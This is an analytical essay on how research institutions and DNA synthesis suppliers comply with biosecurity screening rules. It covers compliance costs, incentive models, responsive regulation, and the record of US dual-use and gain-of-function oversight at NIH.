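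They also describe a feedback loop in which poor implementation leads officials to write more prescriptive rules. These rules add to the burden, so staff and researchers disengage and implementation gets worse. Gillum and Vogel describe a similar loop within institutions, where staff raise concerns that nobody addresses, trust weakens, and people stop reporting problems.

It is doubtful that poor compliance is what causes rules to tighten. Some participants in the Reno workshop blamed the new rules on politics and on knee-jerk reactions from security officials. If they were right, rules would tighten however well universities complied.

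Testing the other links would require records from the same institutions before and after a rule changed. Researchers could track the staff hours spent on each project, how often scientists voluntarily ask the biosafety office for advice, and how many risky projects the institution missed but an outside reviewer caught. If the loop is real, hours should rise, requests for advice should fall and misses should increase, with the largest changes where staff are scarcest. If misses fell instead, the stricter rules would be working, even if people disliked them. Random audits under the 2026 pathogen policy could count misses from now on, but there are no earlier audits to compare them with.

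### What compliance costs

Universities often call these rules "unfunded mandates". The government lets them recover administrative costs through their grants, but only up to a cap of 26%. A university that has reached the cap must pay for any new compliance officer itself.

COGR, an association of research universities and institutes, published cost estimates from 26 of its members in *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022). The estimates cover one year of following federal rules on disclosing researchers' outside funding and affiliations. The 22 larger institutions, each with at least $100 million a year in federal research spending, expected to spend an average of $444,008. Their median was about $269,000, so a few high estimates pulled up the average. The four smaller institutions expected to spend an average of $100,202.

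Smaller institutions paid less in total but more per federal research dollar, about $2.80 for every $1,000 compared with $1 at the larger ones. Four institutions are too few to establish this pattern, but it makes sense because a small college needs much of the same software and training as a large university and has fewer grants to spread the cost over.

A large university can argue more convincingly that the costs of complying with many rules add up than that it can't afford a tenth of one per cent of its federal research money. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites another COGR estimate, of nearly $1.4 million a year at large institutions for NIH's data-sharing policy alone. According to slides on the National Academies website, all federal compliance cost Vanderbilt University about 11% of its non-clinical spending in 2014, most of it in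 the time of staff outside the central compliance offices.

These estimates are probably too high. COGR's respondents were volunteers, and institutions with high costs had the most reason to take part. COGR (2025) has also sent the government proposals for deregulating research, so it benefits if the burden looks heavy.

None of these figures isolates the cost of dual-use review, but one university's staffing suggests how little staff time it can get. In slides for a 2023 meeting of COGR, the university reported that in fiscal year 2018 it had three full-time posts for many compliance duties. Dual-use research shared three-tenths of a post with computer security, cannabis research and deciding whether payments were gifts or grants. By 2023 the unit had ten posts, including 4.9 for research security and four for animal research. The added security posts cost about $420,000 a year. The university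 did find money for compliance while federal demands on research security were growing.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), proposed federal grant rules would expand universities' duty to monitor the partners they share grants with and narrow the range of costs universities can charge to those grants.

### Unable or unwilling?

An institution that didn't want to comply would also say that it lacked the resources. The claim is easy to make and hard for an outsider to check.

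Biosafety officers may also lack the means to comply because university leaders are unwilling to provide them. An officer with one colleague may be unable to review 200 projects properly, but the university's leaders decided how many colleagues to give her. Gillum and Vogel acknowledge that organisations put research output, funding and reputation first, and often treat biosafety as secondary.

Some of what Gillum, Knight and Vogel heard suggests that researchers are unwilling to comply, although they conclude that the problem is instead uncertainty about what compliance means. One participant expected lead scientists to become "wordsmiths" who would describe their projects in ways that avoided review. Others wanted binding regulation, and one noted that a law would bring fines. At one university, the research integrity office saw no point in preparing until funders issued guidance, which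 could have been sensible caution or an excuse. Gillum, Knight and Vogel also cite a 2023 study by Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, who found that high-status lead scientists often resist safety requirements. Such scientists usually have more money and staff than their colleagues, so a lack of means probably does not explain their resistance.

Inability and unwillingness should look different once something changes.

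| What changes | If the institution lacks the means | If the institution lacks the will |
|---|---|---|
| It gets free software, templates or advice | It uses them, especially if it has few staff | It ignores them, or adopts them and rarely uses them |
| A funder pays for a biosafety officer | It reviews more projects and misses fewer | It gives the officer other work and misses as many as before |
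| The government clarifies its definitions | It makes fewer mistakes of both kinds | It flags fewer harmless projects but still misses inconvenient ones |
| The government adds penalties but no money | It produces more paperwork and misses as many as before | It quickly improves |

The third row may be the easiest to check, because it needs no new spending. Reviewers who are merely confused should sometimes flag harmless work and sometimes pass risky work. If nearly all the mistakes let research go ahead, confusion is a poor explanation. The last row is harder to interpret. A penalty might persuade university leaders to hire the staff their biosafety office already wanted, which would mean that the university had the means to comply but the office did not.

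No published study appears to have tested these predictions on research screening. Germany's latest survey of ethics committees allows a partial comparison. Most of the committees surveyed reported no cases in two years. Extra reviewers would have made little difference to those committees, but funding to teach researchers when to consult them might have helped.

Gillum and Moritz recommend staffing grants, shared screening software and trials at a varied group of institutions before any national rollout. Such trials could settle much of the argument if they didn't rely on volunteers, since unwilling institutions are the least likely to volunteer. A funder could instead choose 100 universities, pay for an extra biosafety officer at 50 of them picked at random, and have outside reviewers check a random sample of projects at all 100 a year later. If the universities with the extra officer missed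 as many risky projects as the others, it would be hard to blame a shortage of staff.

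## The case for funding conditions, inspection and penalties

Supporters of compulsory screening argue that each institution pays for its own screening, but the benefit is shared by everybody, including institutions that don't screen. Those institutions save time and money, and careful ones come under pressure to do a little less each year. Supporters can accept that many scientists are conscientious and that many compliance offices are short of staff. In their view, goodwill fades and compliance budgets stay small because nothing happens to an institution that neglects screening.

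Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an August 2026 opinion piece in *The Scientist*, he writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. He warns that a supplier that skips screening may win the order.

### Two suppliers in one market

In an invented example, two suppliers share a market, and screening would cost each $150,000 a year. Each firm's screening makes an attack with synthetic DNA less likely. Because an attack would badly damage both businesses, each firm gains $100,000 a year from its own screening and another $100,000 from its rival's. If only one firm screens, it loses impatient customers to the other, along with $40,000 a year in profit. The table gives each firm's yearly gain or loss compared with neither firm screening.

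| | Firm 2 screens | Firm 2 doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 screens | Firm 1: +$50,000; Firm 2: +$50,000 | Firm 1: −$90,000; Firm 2: +$140,000 |
| Firm 1 doesn't screen | Firm 1: +$140,000; Firm 2: −$90,000 | Both: $0 |

Firm 1 is $90,000 better off not screening, whatever Firm 2 does, and the same is true for Firm 2. So neither screens, although both would earn more if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty of more than $90,000 for not screening would reverse both firms' choices and leave each $50,000 better off. The public would gain too, though the table doesn't include its safety.

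Real firms have more than two options. A supplier under price pressure can keep its screening software but stop calling customers about unusual orders, and outsiders would still count it as a firm that screens. Free riding could therefore weaken implementation for years before it affected adoption. The White House seems to accept the general argument. NTI notes that the preamble to the November 2026 DNA policy describes responsible firms having to compete against firms that skip safeguards.

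Many of the largest suppliers screen, although the table predicts that none will. A firm with most of the market also bears most of the damage from a scandal, so screening may pay for itself. Firms that compete year after year can also keep an agreement to screen as long as their rivals do, and some customers insist on screening. Free riding should then be most common among small suppliers, and Hopkins reports that by 2024 major providers commonly screened while smaller ones were inconsistent.

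Some of the gap may reflect a lack of requirements rather than unwillingness to screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Many of the rest, particularly in poorer countries, have no mandate to screen, often because their governments haven't taken up the subject, and some of these firms might screen if asked.

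Universities compete for discoveries rather than orders, but they face similar pressure. A laboratory that waits for a committee's decision may publish later than a competitor that did not seek approval.

### When compliance pays

Whether a penalty is large enough to change an institution's mind depends on how likely it is. A simple rule puts the incentives together. An institution complies when

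c < p(F + wG) + B

Here c is the cost of complying and p is the chance that someone catches a violation. F is the fine, G is the funding at stake, and w is the chance that the funder withdraws the money once it learns of the violation. B is what the institution gains in reputation and sales by complying.

Suppose screening would cost a university $150,000 a year. The fine for not screening is $250,000, and the university believes there is a 5% chance that the funder would also withdraw its $20 million in grants if it were caught. Nobody outside would notice good screening, so B is zero. Getting caught would cost the university $250,000 plus 5% of $20 million, or $1.25 million on average. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the expected loss is $25,000 and the university saves money by ignoring the rule. At 15%, the expected loss is $187,500, so it complies. The break-even point is 12%.

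The next table varies the university's belief about the funder.

| Chance that the funder withdraws the money (w) | Expected loss when p = 2% | Expected loss when p = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $37,500 |
| 1% | $9,000 | $67,500 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $187,500 |
| 20% | $85,000 | $637,500 |

Audits matter so much because p, the chance of detection, multiplies both the fine and the threat to funding. With p at 2% and w at 5%, doubling the fine adds only $5,000 to the expected loss, while doubling p adds $25,000. A government that changed only the fine would have to raise it to $6.5 million. But if the university thinks the funder will never withdraw a grant, the $20 million grant adds nothing to the expected loss, and even a 15% chance of detection isn't enough.

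To catch a violation, an auditor has to examine the right project and recognise what is wrong with it. If auditors used the full 25% allowance in the 2026 pathogen policy and recognised 60% of the false attestations they saw, the probability p of catching any one false attestation would be 15%. If they audited 3%, it would be under 2%. The same policy, with the same penalties, could therefore succeed or fail depending on the audit budget.

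Funding is a worry for DNA screening. NIST is to do most of the checking, but only "subject to the availability of funding". According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money.

Large universities may face a higher chance of being caught than the audit rate suggests. NTI notes that under the DNA policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. If seven laboratories at the university in the example each had a separate 2% chance of being caught, the chance that auditors would catch at least one would be about 13%, just enough to make screening worthwhile. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue over fraud against the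 federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. An unhappy laboratory manager may therefore be a bigger threat to the university than an auditor.

The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University estimates that about 75% of US life-science research is federally funded. The other quarter has no federal grant to lose, and the funder has no power to fine anyone, so the expected loss from noncompliance is zero however good the auditors are. This is the main argument for following a funding condition with a law.

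### Ignorance, habit and conscience

The rule assumes that an institution knows what it has to do, works out the odds and acts as one person. A virologist who has never heard of her university's review committee isn't calculating any odds. Other researchers comply out of habit, or because their colleagues would think less of them if they didn't. An OECD paper on compliance lists failure to understand the law, loss of belief in it and unfair procedures as causes of non-compliance, along with cost and weak deterrence. Audits would do little to help people understand the law, and clumsy audits could further reduce belief in it, make procedures less fair or weaken people's sense of duty.

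Conscience also influences businesses more than the rule implies. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Even where nursing home inspectors never prosecuted anyone, profit-making homes quite often agreed to expensive changes. Managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. The same manager could act from conscience at one time and for profit at another.

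Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. If 100 research universities divided in the same way, a regime without credible penalties could count on 20 of them, and a regime with credible penalties could count on 95. Bowles's percentages are an administrator's judgement about wartime shopkeepers and manufacturers, so the university figures are only an illustration. His account still suggests that penalties may mainly affect people who are never penalised, by assuring them that they aren't fools for complying.

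People within an institution can have different priorities. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite that without inspectors, the managers would have no power with the owner. An understaffed biosafety officer might say the same about her university's leaders.

### Persuade first, then escalate

Mixed motives make regulation difficult. Treating everyone as a cheat insults the people who were trying to comply, and they may stop trying, but trusting everyone lets the cheats take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation, in which regulators begin with persuasion, get tougher with those who refuse, and forgive those who reform.

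Ayres and Braithwaite took part of their idea from John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a regulator and a firm. The firm does best by cheating in a single round, but cooperation is more profitable over many rounds, because a firm that cheats faces tougher treatment in the next round and can regain the regulator's trust by complying. The regulator's strategy, called tit for tat, suits a firm that cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that it also suits a conscientious firm, because the regulator begins by treating the firm as conscientious.

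Ayres and Braithwaite picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. In their example, an inspector first tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it permanently. Most cases should end with persuasion, at the bottom of the pyramid, which also saves money. They remark that a mining inspectorate that prefers punishment will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

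A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it makes each firm write its own rules, which the government approves and can enforce. If that also fails, the government writes the rules itself, at first with discretion over punishment and finally with mandatory punishment.

The middle steps make the threat believable. A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the stations know that. Research funders have a similar problem, because withdrawing all of a university's life-science money would stop useful research and punish hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong. In the compliance rule, G is enormous and w is tiny. A funder that would freeze $2 million of grants in seven cases out of ten threatens an average loss of $1.4 million, while one that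 would withdraw $20 million in one case out of 20 threatens an average loss of $1 million. The five-year funding bans in the 2026 US policies are a maximum, so agencies could make the threat more credible by publishing a scale of lighter penalties in advance.

Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a firm can gain by holding out and negotiating, even when complying at once would cost it less than the penalty. Increasing penalties and inspections while the firm holds out also removes this reward for delay.

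Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation, partly because firms tend to game a regulator's rewards. If a funder rewarded screening with a bonus for every project a committee flagged, for example, the committee would probably flag projects unnecessarily.

Tit for tat works only if the regulator notices when someone cheats, which is difficult in research screening. A nursing home inspector can see that a resident is tied to a chair, but nobody sees the experiment that a virologist fails to flag, so the enforcement pyramid needs audits as much as a flat fine does. Ayres and Braithwaite also accept that persuasion fails with a determined profit-maximiser whom the regulator will meet only once. Universities and their funders deal with each other for decades, but a small DNA supplier might close before the regulator deals with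 it again. Some violations are also too dangerous for a warning letter, and a regulator that found a supplier knowingly shipping parts of a dangerous virus to strangers would be right to start near the top of the pyramid.

The evidence in the 1992 book is mostly fieldwork and argument. It describes a classification of 96 Australian regulators by enforcement style, which identified a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and think their unused powers made persuasion work. But regulators that were too friendly with industry would also leave their powers unused, and a classification by enforcement style can't distinguish them from benign big guns. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that the strategy's success depends on how well regulators can align the law with people's moral views. Biologists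 who already think that a rule is vague or political may take the first warning letter as confirmation.

### Companies that ask for rules

Some DNA suppliers want the government to regulate them. Gammack calls the industry's shared screening protocol useful but "largely an honor system", and asks for national standards, audits and consequences for companies that ignore the standards. He writes that a regulation without these is no more than a voluntary guideline. He supports S. 3741, a Senate bill that would make screening mandatory. The European Union is considering similar rules in its Biotech Act.

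In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to require suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders and keep records of them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the letter. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, scientists, former national security officials, and executives from Twist Bioscience, Ansa and several other DNA companies. The signatories want records because a buyer could split a dangerous sequence into orders that each look harmless, and records could help investigators trace those orders later.

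The two-firm table shows why a company might sincerely ask for such a law. Both firms prefer a market in which everyone screens, but neither can create one alone. A law would also tell them how much screening is enough. For *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed suppliers and scientists who buy DNA, and nearly all of them said the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as "good enough".

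Supporters of a mandate also have self-interested reasons. Twist and Ansa both belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's voluntary screening body (Quartz, 2026). They already pay for screening, so a mandate would cost them little and their less careful rivals more. Another signatory runs Aclid, which sells screening services and would gain customers. AI companies also have an interest, because screening by DNA suppliers reduces the harm that someone could do with their models' help, and other companies would carry out the screening. Hovde and colleagues, who favour a mandate, openly present it as protection for American firms against cheaper and less secure foreign competitors.

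None of this makes the signatories wrong, and many of the academics who signed have no obvious commercial stake. But Gammack overstates the case when he writes that synthetic DNA providers ask for regulation, which implies that they all do. Hovde and colleagues name four companies that control much of the bulk market: IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Only Twist had executives among the signatories. One IDT scientist signed, but nobody from GenScript or Thermo Fisher did. Not signing the letter doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes regulation.

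### Would a mandate protect large companies?

Critics worry that large suppliers will welcome rules that small rivals can't afford. People in this debate call this regulatory capture, though the term more generally means a regulator serving the industry it oversees. If screening costs every supplier $150,000 a year, that is 0.15% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales and 7.5% for one with $2 million. Small universities have the same problem with research security rules.

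Hovde and colleagues published a reply in January 2026, before the open letter. They argue that manufacturing at scale has kept newcomers out of the bulk market far more than screening has, and that the four large companies would still compete fiercely. Dozens of smaller firms make long or difficult sequences, where screening is a small part of the cost. Suppliers can use free screening software, and many already screen because they sell to federally funded researchers. Finally, the government could adapt the rules to a company's size, for instance by requiring only light documentation from a start-up that works closely with each customer.

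The point about specialist firms is persuasive, but the one about the four large companies is weaker because critics already agree that large companies can afford to comply. Free software helps less than it seems to, since Hovde and colleagues themselves say the expensive part is paying skilled people to review the orders it flags. They also write that few experts consider capture a serious risk here, but Hopkins, who supports mandatory screening, lists it as a risk. Hopkins recommends public NIST standards and a larger market of independent screening companies so that small suppliers needn't build their own systems.

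Lighter requirements for small companies protect competition, but a malicious buyer would look for the supplier with the lightest requirements. Revenue is a poor basis for deciding which companies qualify, because a start-up that knows all its customers personally may deserve lighter requirements, while a small company that takes anonymous orders through a website doesn't.

Large companies could also influence what the standard says. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that money will corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part alongside government and industry. For DNA screening, independent scientists could help choose the test sequences, and NIST could publish how often each supplier caught them. Twist and Ansa would then risk embarrassment like every other supplier. To protect small suppliers without exempting them, a government could pay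 experts to review their flagged orders.

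## Do scientists and institutions flag their own risky research?

Review committees and penalties have no effect on a risky project that nobody flags. In American pathogen research, the scientist who wants to do a project has usually been the first to judge its risk. US policies since 2012, two government pauses and a search of NIH's grants give some evidence of whether scientists and institutions flag their own risky work, but several of the most useful numbers have never been published.

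### The 2012 and 2014 policies

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the policy debate to the 2011 dispute over two NIH-funded H5N1 bird flu projects. In March 2012 the US government published a policy meant to catch such projects earlier.

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded or carried out. Staff looked for projects that used any of 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. They then assessed whether each project was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful. If so, they decided whether the project met the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Agencies reported the totals for each step to the president's homeland security adviser.

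The 2014 policy required every institution it covered to have a review entity and a way of evaluating possible DURC by 24 September 2015, according to ASPR's *Implementation of the Institutional DURC Policy*. A scientist who worked with a listed agent had to tell the review entity and say whether she thought the project could have any of the seven effects. The review entity checked her answer and decided whether the project was DURC. If it was, the institution had 30 days to notify the agency that funded it. The review entity, the scientist and the agency then worked out a risk mitigation plan, which could change the experiments, tighten security or limit what the scientist published. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding for that project and for other life-science research.

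Under this design, using a listed agent was enough to send a project to the committee, whether or not the scientist thought the work was dangerous. A project on any other pathogen could bypass an American committee entirely unless the institution chose to look further. Germany's ethics committees instead depend largely on researchers coming to them.

The policy also bound fewer institutions than its title suggests. According to OMB.report, a website that republishes federal paperwork filings, the policy applied to institutions in the United States only if they received federal money for life-science research and also did or sponsored research with at least one of the 15 agents.

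| Institution | Research | What the 2014 policy required |
|---|---|---|
| US university with federal life-science money | Listed agent, federal grant | Review, and notice to the funding agency if the project is DURC |
| The same university | Listed agent, private money | Review, and referral to NIH if the project is DURC |
| The same university | Agents outside the list only | Nothing |
| US company with no federal life-science money | Listed agent | Nothing, though the government encouraged it to follow the policy |
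| Foreign institution | Listed agent, US grant | Compliance with the policy |

Institutions also had to train everyone who worked with the listed agents and keep the training records for years. The White House budget office approved the compliance paperwork in February 2016, more than four months after the policy took effect, and renewed it three times, most recently in January 2023. Training records don't measure whether researchers who took a course on DURC later recognised any.

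### The missing counts

The most useful public figure comes from GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review of how the US health department and its agencies judge risky pathogen research. NIH officials told GAO that the agency had supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. Many grants run for several years, so adding up the yearly figures would count some projects more than once.

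NIH supports around 50,000 competitive grants, so the policy's first step picked out well under 1% of them. The number of those projects that turned out to be DURC isn't public. Health department agencies reported on such projects to the White House in December 2024 but didn't release the figures. Two agencies, the Food and Drug Administration and ASPR, which funds medical defences against outbreaks and attacks, have told GAO that as of December 2024 they had funded no DURC and no research on enhanced pandemic pathogens.

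There doesn't seem to be a public count of the institutions the 2014 policy covered either. The policy's 15 agents are all select agents, which laboratories must register to hold, and fewer than 300 organisations have been registered at any one time since 2015. The policy therefore probably covered a few hundred institutions at most.

Low numbers could mean that very little research is dangerous. Most biologists never work with the agents on the list, and many who do are developing tests or treatments. The FDA told GAO that it had never refused to fund or approve a pathogen project because of the research risks. This would be true if dangerous projects were rare, but also if the FDA seldom recognised them.

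The counts leave out some research because the list of 15 agents didn't include any coronaviruses, even though some were already select agents. In October 2022, a team at Boston University posted a study of a laboratory-made version of the virus that causes COVID-19. An official at NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, said the team should have told the institute beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. Whether or not the team had a duty to tell NIAID, a count based on the 15 agents would not have included the study.

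Under-reporting is harder to judge. A scientist would have trouble hiding the use of a listed agent, because government inspectors check the laboratories that hold such agents. She had more freedom in predicting an experiment's effects, and her committee could be too generous in accepting her prediction. But under the 2012 policy, federal agencies also reviewed the projects they funded, so at least two groups should have looked at each one. No agency appears to have published how often it found DURC in projects that an institution had cleared, which would give outsiders a fairly direct measure of how well institutions flag their own work.

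### When outsiders asked

The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, carried out the best-known outside check on institutional biosafety committees. In 2004 it asked nearly 400 of them for their meeting minutes. NIH requires institutions that receive its money for genetic engineering research to have these committees and to give the minutes to any member of the public who asks.

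*Mandate for Failure* (2004), the Sunshine Project's report, describes committees that hadn't met for years, committees that approved work with little or no discussion, and institutions that ignored the request for minutes or blacked out much of what they sent. The group opposed much of the biodefence research that was expanding at the time, and it chose which examples to highlight. Some idle committees may have had nothing to review. The committees also existed mainly to prevent accidents, so their minutes are only indirect evidence about screening for misuse. Still, the idle committees weren't reviewing any research, and many institutions evidently didn't expect anyone to ask for their minutes.

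The same group later uncovered a more serious failure. In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a select agent. The law required the university to report the infection, but it didn't do so until April 2007, and then only because the Sunshine Project had requested its records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The university had failed to report even though a worker had fallen ill, the legal duty was clear and backed by penalties, and staff didn't need to make any difficult judgement about dual use.

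Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the approved minutes of new biosafety committee meetings on a public website. It has also begun publishing the committees' membership lists. The Sunshine Project requested minutes by letter, but anyone can now read new ones online. Readers will be able to identify committees that rarely meet or never question a project, but the minutes won't include projects that scientists withheld from their committees.

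In 2005, three large British funders, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, announced a joint policy on research that others could misuse. They added a question about misuse to their application forms and told referees and funding committees to consider the risk too. The funders' early accounts mention only a handful of flagged applications, and none refused on these grounds.

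The British result is mildly reassuring because referees had to answer as well as applicants. If many applicants had been concealing obviously dangerous plans, the referees should have noticed more of them. But referees come from the same field as the applicants and may share their assumptions about what is normal. They also see only a plan, and an experiment can become worrying after the grant has started. Nobody seems to have asked security specialists to review a random sample of the applications that raised no concern.

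### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that officials expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The 2012 pause, by contrast, was the influenza researchers' own decision.

NIH did much of the flagging itself, searching its grants for projects that seemed to fit and writing to the scientists. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later let at least ten of them continue, so the list made by agency staff also needed a lot of correction. Some scientists had argued that the pause's wording covered work needed for public health, including developing animal models for testing treatments. The exemptions suggest that NIH came to agree in many cases, or at least found the benefits large enough to let the work continue.

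The White House also asked everyone already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whether their funding was public or private. It is unknown whether researchers without federal funding, over whom the government had the least power, complied. They didn't have to tell the government what they were working on, and no agency collected their answers. They may not have been running any such experiments in the first place.

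One dispute from these years concerned a grantee's judgement of its own work. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation with a grant to study bat coronaviruses, whether its plans fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they didn't, and NIH accepted this on condition that EcoHealth stop the work and tell NIH immediately if a result passed a set limit. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, and EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its 2018 progress report. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively, and that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee it.

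NIH staff raised the question in 2016, then relied on EcoHealth to tell them when the limit had been passed. A self-reporting rule works only if someone reads the reports, and if EcoHealth's account is right, the information was in a routine report but nobody at NIH acted on it.

### Four projects in more than seven years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new framework for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework covered proposed research if funding agencies could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use a version made more transmissible or more virulent. It generally excluded work needed for disease surveillance or vaccine production.

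An institution's committee reviewed the work first. NIH staff then decided whether the proposal might fit the definition and, if so, referred it to a group of experts from across the department. That group applied eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks and whether the scientists could respond properly to an accident.

GAO, citing ASPR's website, reports that NIH had referred four projects by July 2025. Scientists changed three of them, or dropped parts, to make them acceptable for funding. The fourth never received funding. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes to increase the benefits and lower the risks, but they found no safer method that could answer the same scientific question.

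The small number could be a sign that the framework was working. A committee at NIAID looked at proposals before they reached the department and told scientists they could go through the department's review, remove or alter the work that would trigger it, or submit a new proposal. Removing a risky experiment at that stage made the research safer without adding to the count of four. The prospect of a long review may also have discouraged some scientists from proposing such work.

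The framework may also have missed projects it should have caught. In the 2024 survey, biosafety staff reported such research at far more institutions than had submitted any to the department, though some of it may have fallen outside the framework.

GAO had criticised the framework in January 2023. The health department hadn't explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so two funding agencies could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal. GAO recommended standard terms for identifying proposals to refer, and asked the department to tell the public more about who carried out the reviews and how they applied the criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and as of December 2025 it hadn't acted on either.

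The government's biosecurity advisers reached similar conclusions that month. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for more disclosure, reports that the advisers found wide gaps in oversight and that privately funded risky research went largely unseen.

A replacement policy issued in May 2024 would have merged the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017 and extended them to many more agents. Scientists would still have made the first assessment of their own research. Institutions had until 6 May 2025 to prepare.

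### The search of NIH's grants in 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement took more than 14 months. Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, noted in July 2025 that the older policies still governed such research. Institutions were therefore using a list of 15 agents for their routine reviews while NIH looked for a much broader category of work.

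In May, NIH began by telling everyone with an NIH award to look for potentially dangerous projects and work out how to stop them safely, as described in its *Implementation Update*. It gave its in-house researchers similar instructions and told them to consult their biosafety officers, who were also reviewing the agency's projects.

The request became an order on 18 June. NIH said in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other such projects. It would accept no requests for exceptions. Award holders had until 30 June to report any projects that met the definition and that NIH hadn't already identified.

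By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and opposed the suspensions. It also cited a letter that *Science* had obtained, in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told the White House about another 172 awards that NIH might suspend.

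The tuberculosis bacterium isn't among the 15 agents in the 2014 policy, so that policy wouldn't have required institutions to review these projects as possible DURC. Twelve of the 22 fell under the order's provision on resistance to treatment or escaping detection. Treatment Action Group argued that most of the suspended studies used common methods to understand how the bacterium resists antibiotics, and that some aimed to weaken it. The group has an interest in tuberculosis funding, but its complaint raises a real difficulty, because scientists can't reliably flag their own work if a standard method in their field becomes "dangerous" when officials change the definition.

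The number of projects flagged at NIH has varied enormously with the rule and with who applied it.

| What NIH was looking for | Projects |
|---|---|
| Research with any of the 15 listed agents | About 200 to 300 a year |
| Research covered by the 2014 funding pause | 21 at first, at least ten of them later exempted |
| Enhanced pandemic pathogens referred to the department, 2017 to July 2025 | 4 |
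| Dangerous gain-of-function research suspended by late July 2025 | More than 40 |
| Further awards flagged for possible suspension in 2025 | 172 |

NIH's experts and its leaders disagreed about the last two rows. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement that NIAID staff had identified projects that could fall under the definition, then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. According to Treatment Action Group, citing *The Washington Post*, he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

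Depending on how much they trust scientists, people could see the shorter list as experts protecting their field or as specialists removing false alarms. Both readings fit the facts, because no independent reviewer has published an assessment of the same projects. NIH said it would make its final decisions under the new oversight policy. If the reviewers clear most of the projects that NIAID staff removed from the list, the staff's judgement will look sound.

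Some projects were reported by institutions and others were found by NIH, but NIH doesn't appear to have published the two groups separately, which would be needed to compare them. NIH could have learned a lot by asking institutions to report every project they thought fitted the definition, without telling them what it had found, and then comparing the lists.

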